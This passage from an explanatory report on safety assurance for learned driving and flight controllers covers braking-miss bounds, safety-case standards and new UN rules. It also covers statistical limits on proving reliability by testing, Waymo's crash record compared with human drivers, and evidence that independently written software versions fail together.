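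At 90 km/h a car needs about 45 metres to stop on a good road. If the braking threshold is 70 metres, the car takes one second to cover the 25 metres between those distances. At ten estimates per second, the system has ten chances to trigger the brakes in time, and the car hits the object only if all ten estimates exceed 70 metres.

Ten pictures taken within a second are nearly the same, so a network that does not recognise a grey sofa in the first will probably not recognise it in the last. If each estimate failed one time in a thousand, treating the failures as independent would give a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that all ten fail, which is far too low. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore assume the worst about the dependence between estimates. The chance that every estimate fails cannot exceed the chance that the most reliable one does, so they credit the system with one miss per thousand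 objects.

The risk to the vehicle is that probability multiplied by the rate at which objects appear:

collisions per km ≤ (objects per km) × (probability of a miss)

If surveys show fewer than one object per 100 km and tests show fewer than one miss per thousand objects, the car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. Each bound could be wrong, and in the worst case the chances of error add up, so two bounds at 95% confidence support a combined claim at 90%.

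For a target of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues require fewer than one object per thousand kilometres of road and a less than one in a thousand chance that the system misses an object. If the true values are half those limits, the developer needs 15,922 test approaches and a survey of about 26,500 km of road for a combined confidence of 90%. The system passes if it misses no more than ten objects in the approaches, and the survey passes if it finds no more than sixteen. Each part has about a four in five chance of passing, so both will pass about two times in three. Demonstrating the same target at 90% confidence by driving alone would take 2.3 million km without a collision.

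The method can also show that a system is unsafe, by making the generous assumption that its estimates fail independently. In practice, neighbouring estimates tend to err together, which makes it more likely that all of them fail. If a system has only three chances to brake and misses each with 50% probability, at least one approach in eight ends in a collision. With one object per 100 km, the car crashes about every 800 km. When the pessimistic bound is too high to pass the system and the generous one is too low to fail it, the developer learns only that more detail is needed.

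The multiplication can understate the risk if developers average the miss rate over driving time instead of over the objects the car meets. Suppose the network misses one object in 10,000 on dry days and one in 50 during storms at night, which make up 5% of driving time. Averaged over driving time, it misses about one in 900. But storms bring down branches, and if half of all the objects on the road are there during storms, the car misses about one in 100 of the objects it meets. Vaicenavicius and colleagues define the probability correctly, for an object picked at random from the route, but a developer who collects test images evenly over the year would get the lower figure.

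Their model also treats unnecessary braking as an annoyance, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A developer can always reduce misses by making the system brake more readily, but this endangers drivers behind. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) lists unintended hard braking, insufficient braking and interrupted braking as separate hazardous behaviours, and a real analysis would need a calculation for each. Vaicenavicius and colleagues raise a deeper worry about rare combinations of conditions. Engineers who understand how the system works can anticipate many of them, but the researchers suspect that only "brute force testing" would do for a black box.

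### What a learned component adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, was published in December 2024 to connect the two older standards to machine-learned components. The result of the calculation above, less than one miss per thousand objects, becomes a safety requirement for the network. Developers must describe the input space in which the requirement applies, such as object sizes, distances, light and dirt on the lens. They derive data requirements from that description and analyse how the data could be flawed, for instance because the people who labelled the images left out tyres lying flat on the road. The document also covers testing, monitoring in service and confidence in the training tools, and developers present the results in a written assurance argument.

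Much of this resembles EASA's learning assurance. The clearest difference is that ISO/PAS 8800 has no ceiling like the aviation committee's Level C, so a developer may use it for a network whose failure could kill. It also sets no pass mark. Developers derive the acceptable miss rate from the vehicle-level criterion, so if the obstacle statistics are wrong, even a perfectly executed training process will meet the wrong requirement.

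### Tracing one claim through a safety case

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that UL first published in 2020, describes how to combine the material from the road-vehicle approach into a safety case. It gives long lists of topics that the case must cover or justify omitting, and it requires an independent assessment, but it prescribes no tests or performance figures. It also introduces safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show in service whether a claim still holds. If the braking argument assumes one object per thousand kilometres and the fleet's logs show three, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair, even if no vehicle has crashed.

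The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York provides reusable argument structures for the same purpose. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It divides this claim into safety inside a defined operating context and safety outside it, since a car will sometimes leave its context by accident. Inside the context, the developer argues that the system sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario by following a "safe operating concept", a specification of safe behaviour that takes account of those scenarios. The developer then derives requirements from that specification for each level of the design, and eventually supports them with evidence.

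| Claim | Support | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car is sufficiently safe throughout its life | Separate arguments for operation inside and outside the context | Somebody has an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" |
| Inside the context, all hazardous scenarios are sufficiently mitigated | A list of scenarios and a safe operating concept that deals with each | The list is complete |
| The car hits less than one stationary object per million km | The object rate multiplied by the miss probability | The brakes work and the objects do not move |
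| Objects appear less than once per 1,000 km | A survey of about 26,500 km, at 98% confidence | The surveyed roads resemble next year's roads |
| The car misses less than one object in 1,000 | 15,922 approaches, at 92% confidence | The approaches are independent, match the objects on real roads and used the network now in the car |

The last two rows contain the repeatability assumption. The row for the list of scenarios has no number, and work on the rows below it cannot make up for a scenario missing from the list.

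Hawkins and colleagues recognise this weakness. Their structure marks where the developer must add a further argument about confidence, for example that the list of hazardous scenarios is sufficient. They leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others, noting that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a comparable conventional one. Their guidance also stops at deployment and refers readers to a companion document, AMLAS, for the learned components.

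A safety case can become a formality, because the organisation that wants approval writes it. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and exploded, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An independent assessor helps, provided the assessor can see the data and has time to question it.

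### When one network does all the driving

The braking calculation works because the car has a perception module whose performance can be measured and a separate braking rule that anyone can read. Many developers are abandoning that division in favor of end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images into a planned path or directly into steering and braking. Nvidia engineers demonstrated a network that steered this way in 2016, and in 2024 Tesla replaced most of its hand-written city-driving code with an end-to-end network. Training the whole network together optimizes every layer for driving well and avoids the errors that arise when one module passes a simplified picture of the world to the next.

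For a safety engineer, though, "probability of a missed object" may no longer mean anything, because the network produces no list of objects to check. If the vehicle hits a sofa, nobody can tell whether the network failed to detect the sofa, misclassified it as a plastic bag, or detected it and steered badly, and each fault would need a different remedy.

Some developers train the network as a whole but have it output intermediate results that people can read, such as detected objects, lane markings and predicted movements. UniAD, a research system from 2023, does this. These outputs help engineers diagnose mistakes, but they do not restore the calculation, because the planning layers may draw on other signals inside the network. The car could list the sofa correctly and still hit it, or avoid a sofa missing from the list. A low error rate in the list therefore puts no limit on the collision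 rate unless the developer can show that the planner follows the list.

Other developers put a separate check after the network. In a system Waymo described in December 2025, another onboard layer validates the paths the learned driver proposes. The hazard analysis then has a boundary between components again, and the safety argument rests largely on the checker.

Hazard analysis from the outside also still works, because engineers can list what the whole car might do wrong without knowing why, as they can for the pitch network. Half of the braking calculation still applies, since the rate of objects on the road does not depend on the car's software. A developer can put the complete car through thousands of approaches, count the collisions and multiply the collision rate by the rate of objects, as before.

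Safety evidence is harder to reuse after updating an end-to-end network. Vaicenavicius and colleagues could replace a camera and still use their road survey and braking analysis. Retraining an end-to-end network to correct its response to bridge shadows changes the same weights that handle merging and pedestrians, so every behavioural claim in the safety case needs new evidence. Developers of such systems therefore rely more on large simulated test suites and driving records like Waymo's than on arguments about individual components.

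### Which rules now require a safety case

The most important change came on 24 June 2026, when the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two texts because countries approve cars in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each country decides how much of it to put into domestic law.

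Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object by the end of January 2027. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for comments on the other text, the proposed global technical regulation, in January 2026. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (NHTSA, 2026) leaves open which parts, if any, the United States will adopt.

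Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the draft contains no single performance figure and centres on the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reprints the forum's session reports, including an explanation by Japan's representative in March that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another legal summary, adds that manufacturers must report events such as collisions and driving outside the ODD. It also notes that the software may not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving, which amounts to requiring a frozen policy between updates.

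The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* reports that an amendment to the accompanying guidance treats this as a general concept. Under the amendment, manufacturers may apply the concept through a reference-driver model, rules of good behaviour or both, as long as they explain their choice. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule with safety cases that nobody can compare. The guidance was still a draft when GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) listed it for the working party's September session.

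British law has a similar benchmark. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the roads safer than they would be without them. The Act sets no maximum failure rate and largely leaves the form of the evidence to regulations. In 2025 ministers said they would bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

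The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, has manufacturers set acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them, as SOTIF does. The regulation suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. At an average of 50 km/h, that means one death in 500 million km. The figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is reasonable compared with that of similar transport. The Concorde officials allowed the same hourly rate for all of an airliner's systems combined, though for severe accidents rather than deaths.

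The EU scheme initially let manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. For these systems, the EU relied on scenario tests. Testers put a "smallest relevant object" behind a curve, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space, and the car must stop for it. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies it. A car that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass all these tests with a larger dummy, unless the approval authority uses its power to demand more.

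## The case from the operating record

A safety case depends on a list of hazardous scenarios that nobody can prove complete. Some engineers and statisticians would rather test the finished vehicle on the roads where it will work, first with a safety driver and then in a small driverless service. They would compare its crash rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same places. During these tests, the vehicle would meet hazards such as polished tankers and grey sofas, including ones no engineer imagined, about as often as it will in later service.

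Supporters of this approach argue that a controller's internal workings don't matter. A hand-written program, an end-to-end network and a human being each crash at some rate, which can be measured in the same way by counting crashes. Licensing authorities accept human drivers after a short test, without requiring an explanation of how their brains recognise a pedestrian.

Counting also weights each fault by how often it does harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team can spend years hunting for faults like these without making the product noticeably safer, whereas driving tends to expose the faults that cause frequent failures first.

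### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system faces n independent trials and fails each one with the same unknown probability p. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

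p ≈ 3/n

An engineer who sees no failure in n trials can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/n, because a higher probability would produce a failure-free record less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

For 1,100 test approaches, Hoeffding's inequality left a margin of 3.7 percentage points. If the network gets through all 1,100 without a failure, the zero-failure bound is 3/1,100, or 0.27%. This bound is smaller because it uses the fact that no failure occurred, whereas Hoeffding's formula holds for any error rate. Failures weaken the bound but don't make it useless. The numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. The same numerators work for miles or hours if the event is rare and happens at a constant average rate.

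The formula contains no term for the controller. Its set-up is demanding because it requires the repeatability assumption to hold and the policy to stay frozen. Strictly, a developer who retrains the network after a crash should therefore restart the count from zero.

### How many miles a claim about deaths takes

*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, applied the bound to road deaths. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is 3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously since 2009.

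Those 275 million miles show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver, and even a safer fleet will usually fail the test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5% chance of no deaths. A fleet that is 20% safer would average 2.4 deaths and have about a 9% chance of none.

To reliably demonstrate a 20% improvement over human drivers, the developer has to drive 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 124 deaths and the safer fleet about 99. Chance typically shifts a count of 99 by about ten either way, so a gap of 25 is large enough to detect at 95% confidence in four trials out of five. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

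| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

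Demonstrating a larger improvement takes far fewer miles. If the cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would be enough. Human drivers would average a little over six deaths in that distance. The fleet would pass the test if it had two or fewer, which would happen about 87% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives, which is close to what supporters of limited service propose. Injury crashes can reveal an unsafe system early. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the cities where it operates. A fleet with ten times that rate would have about four in its first 100,000 miles, and the operator could withdraw it then.

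### Why the method suits cars better than aircraft

By 2024 the American road death rate was 1.20 per 100 million miles, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. At an average of 30 mph, that is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour, about 360 times lower.

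| | A car held to the human death rate | One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per hour | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | 8.3 million | 3 billion |
| Time for 1,000 vehicles running 12 hours a day | About 2 years | Nearly 700 years |

A large robotaxi company can collect the first amount of evidence while its cars are earning money. The comparison favors cars somewhat, because their limit covers every death on the road from any cause, while 10⁻⁹ is the share of a single failure condition. The Concorde officials' total for all systems, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is less than four times tighter than the car figure. But a learned pitch controller would be one function among many, so it would have to meet the smaller limit, whereas a learned driver can be judged against the total rate of road deaths.

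The choice of benchmark also matters within road transport. Showing that a system meets the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million failure-free hours, or 900 million miles at 30 mph.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the only operating record large enough to test these ideas. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller totals in Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance they had 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's benchmark for human drivers.

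| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The benchmark predicts about 1,024 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 183, including crashes that other drivers caused. The percentage reduction was largest for single-vehicle crashes (2 injury crashes against a predicted 72), followed by intersection crashes (15 against 404) and pedestrian crashes (7 against 93).

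The reduction was smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car waiting in traffic can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Unnecessary braking would also add to these crashes, and the totals do not separate the two causes.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

American operators must report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Until a change in 2025, these reports covered even trivial contacts, while police files contain only the crashes that people choose to report. Waymo therefore concentrates on outcomes that both sources record fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It calculates the human rate as the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes per mile that people drive on surface streets in the counties where it operates.

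The human crash rate used as a benchmark has to count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have one crash in 200 miles, but each has had a crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that collides with somebody after 100 miles has done as well as they have, but it would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash in 200 miles. The gap is nearly as large in the 2022 national statistics, which show 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

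The next adjustment is for place. Taxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more. If a county has two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and local drivers do a quarter of their driving downtown, the county rate is three. A fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should face a benchmark of five. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues reweighted the human rate by small map areas to make this adjustment. They estimated that Waymo's commercial launch in San Francisco moved its driving to places where the human rate was over 30% above the county average. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in the Bay Area, and removing an uplift of that size from the benchmark would still leave a reduction of 87%.

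Waymo also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. The estimate is national, and reporting habits differ from place to place. Without the correction, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes because it knows of no good estimate of how many go unreported, so any such crash missing from the police files makes human drivers look safer than they are.

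### What the record shows about deaths

At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would cause 3.3 deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a count of fatal crashes because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It counts them among crashes causing serious injury or worse, of which it has had about three, compared with a predicted 58. Two of the three happened in the Bay Area and one in Phoenix, so the published total includes at most three fatal crashes.

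| Fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, the record would only just put the fleet below the national figure of 1.20. With one, the data would be compatible with both a fleet much safer than human drivers and one about 45% worse. Crashes that other drivers cause complicate the count further. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

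The predicted number is also uncertain, partly because it depends on whether we count deaths or vehicles in fatal crashes. If the average fatal crash involves 1.5 vehicles and kills 1.1 people, 3.3 deaths correspond to about 4.4 vehicles. Location makes a larger difference. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the 50 largest American urban areas and found that vehicles in Memphis were in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as those in Boston. The rate was 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekday days. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the national average is about three times too high for Boston's surface streets and three times too low for Memphis's. Over Waymo's mileage, that would mean about one expected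 death at Boston's rate and about ten at Memphis's.

The serious-injury category gives much firmer evidence. With three crashes observed, the fleet's true expected number is at most 7.8 with 95% confidence, so if the benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 87%. Applying that reduction to deaths requires assuming that the learned driver's serious crashes are about as likely to kill as those of human drivers. They may be less likely to, since Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and can't be impaired by alcohol. But a system that occasionally fails to detect a person while driving at full speed might have few serious crashes and a high proportion of deaths among them. Counting deaths and serious injuries together prevents a system from looking safer because its crashes kill people who would otherwise have been seriously injured.

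Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results support the case, provided the simulated road users behave like real ones.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. The company says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles drunk people drive. Kalra and Paddock give figures that allow a rough test of how much this choice matters. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares applied to serious crashes, and removing all those crashes did not reduce the miles driven, the benchmark would fall from 58 serious crashes to 27, compared with about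 three for Waymo. These assumptions are the least favorable to Waymo that the figures allow.

Human drivers also use older cars, on average, than a taxi company does. Swiss Re, a reinsurer working with Waymo, addressed this by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Liability claims largely reflect fault, so comparing them also addresses the complaint that raw crash counts ignore blame.

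Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside to injure, which must account for some of the fall in injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, lists occupancy among the main pitfalls in such data. Waymo's best answer is that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Other differences are harder to remove. Waymo has only annual averages for human mileage, so it cannot match the time of day, and its cities get no appreciable snow. The published comparison leaves out freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. These points limit where the result applies, but they do not show that it is wrong for the roads it covers.

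The same is true of remote assistance, in which a car requests help from a human agent in a confusing situation. Waymo argues that the car is still autonomous, but the record reflects the combined performance of the cars and agents. A company that cut the number of agents would therefore need new evidence.

Popov (2026), a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, has a more basic objection in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A single crash rate per mile treats miles on sunny and flooded streets alike, even though the conditions differ. He would estimate the crash rate in each operating condition and the share of miles driven in it, multiply the two, and add the results across conditions.

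His method can raise the estimated crash rate after a period with no crashes. Suppose an assessor estimates one crash per million miles in dry weather and ten in heavy rain, where the cars have little experience, and expects heavy rain for 5% of miles. The overall estimate is 1.45. The fleet then drives on without a crash, and the two estimates fall to 0.8 and 8, but heavy rain turns out to cover 20% of miles, so the overall estimate rises to 2.24. An assessor who tracked only total miles and crashes would have reported an improvement. Waymo's adjustment for place accounts for only some of these changes in driving conditions, since it separates miles by location but not by weather or hour.

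Waymo's employees wrote most of the research behind its benchmark, although journals have reviewed the methods and anyone can download the data. The best independent check is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars did slightly worse than people.

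The 68% reduction depends heavily on judgment, because the researchers kept only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads that involved engaged automation. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. Counting injuries requires less judgment, and the independent result for injuries nearly matches Waymo's own.

### What other operators have published

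No other American operator of driverless cars publishes the mileage needed for such a comparison. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. In the IIHS study, Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 50 crashes serious enough for a police report, and Amazon's Zoox had 10, but without mileage the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by identifying which types of crash are over-represented. This method can reveal a weakness but not how often it leads to a crash.

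Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* (2023) covered 5.6 million miles by ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, who had one crash of any kind per 15,414 miles and one with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,027 miles. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) used the injury-risk rate to set a test plan. They assumed that one party is mainly to blame in each crash, so they doubled the distance to about 170,000 miles per crash caused. The plan requires three times that distance, about 510,000 miles, without a failure.

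By Jäger and colleagues' count, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1.24 million miles in San Francisco by February 2024 and had caused five crashes. The researchers could not tell from the reports whether none, one or two of these crashes had carried a meaningful risk of injury. If two did, the required mileage rises to 6.3 × 170,000, or about 1.07 million miles, so the fleet passes even in that worst case. They had to assign blame themselves from short reports, and their plan could not cover deaths because the ride-hailing data did not include them.

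Tesla reports crash rates for cars whose driver-assistance system needs constant human supervision. These rates measure the software and its supervisor together, and *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains why outsiders cannot easily check such figures. Police records do not show whether such a system was engaged at the time of a crash, and national averages cover different roads and older cars and use other definitions of a crash. Before relying on the operating record of any company except Waymo, a regulator would therefore have to require that company to report its miles.

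## The case that testing cannot reach the rates aviation demands

A robotaxi company can collect its crash record while carrying passengers, but an aircraft manufacturer needs evidence before carrying any, and for a failure rate hundreds of times lower than the rate of road deaths. In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that no feasible amount of testing could provide that evidence. They were writing about ordinary software, but their arithmetic applies unchanged to a neural network because they treated the software as a black box, testing it only by supplying inputs and checking outputs.

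### Waiting for one failure

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, began with the reason that software has a failure rate at all. A program's mistakes are fixed, but the inputs that expose them arrive in an unpredictable order, so the wrong answers do too. If a program fails on each input with probability p and receives K inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

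1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ, or about Ktp when p is very small.

The two NASA engineers set the requirement at a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once every ten billion hours (10 ÷ 10⁻⁹). Running more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
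| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Even with 10,000 copies, a single failure after 114 years of testing would be weak evidence about the failure rate. By the zero-failure bound, 95% confidence requires three times as long without a failure. Their requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour because they allow a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours.

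Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at how much a clean record allows an engineer to predict. As Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, restates their answer, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. The result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, if the engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

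t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, a controller has a 50% chance of running another 10,000 hours without one, and a 99.9% chance of completing its next ten-hour flight without one. Butler and Finelli's requirement for that flight is 99.9999999%, which the formula gives only after ten billion failure-free hours.

### Why the trend does not help

Developers repair the faults that testing exposes, so a program's early failures are a poor guide to the finished version's reliability. To apply a reliability-growth model, engineers record the time between failures throughout testing as they remove faults, fit a curve to the improvement, and extend it to the current version.

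Butler and Finelli applied this to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted line drops by a factor of about four with each repair. If the program reads ten inputs per second, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions means a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted line reaches that probability after 23 repairs. But engineers cannot repair a fault until they have seen it, and the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, or once in 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, and all these figures assume that the trend continues unchanged far beyond the data.

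In real projects, reliability improves more slowly as testing goes on. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less.

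He considers it a more serious problem for safety-critical software, whatever rate it has to meet, that the last repair may have introduced a new fault. The program's history before the repair gives no information about that. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count, as with a retrained network.

### Why separate versions do not help enough

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by multiplying the modest rates of independent parts. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output.

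Suppose a system takes the majority vote of three versions, each of which gives a wrong answer on one input in a million, a rate that testing can feasibly establish. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, so at one input per second the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If they are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

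In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet on some inputs eight versions failed together, and joint failures were so common that the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

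According to Littlewood, separately written versions of a program do not fail independently, partly because programmers tend to make similar mistakes. He adds that even if the teams had nothing in common, their versions would still tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a random tenth of those. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is 1% × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand.

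*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 accepted versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115. Many versions, across different AI vendors and programming languages, made the same geometry error, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that encloses them. Across every possible group of three versions, voting still reduced mean failures from 387 per million inputs to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million, because voting cannot correct an error that two of the three versions share.

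Butler and Finelli's deeper objection is that experiments cannot establish independence at the rates that matter, though they can refute it. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million. Engineers could test for a hundred years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is about 10⁻⁷.

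The same objection would apply to several networks trained separately in one simulator. Their weights would differ, but if the simulator modeled icing badly, they would all have learned from that flawed model.

### Testing faster than real time

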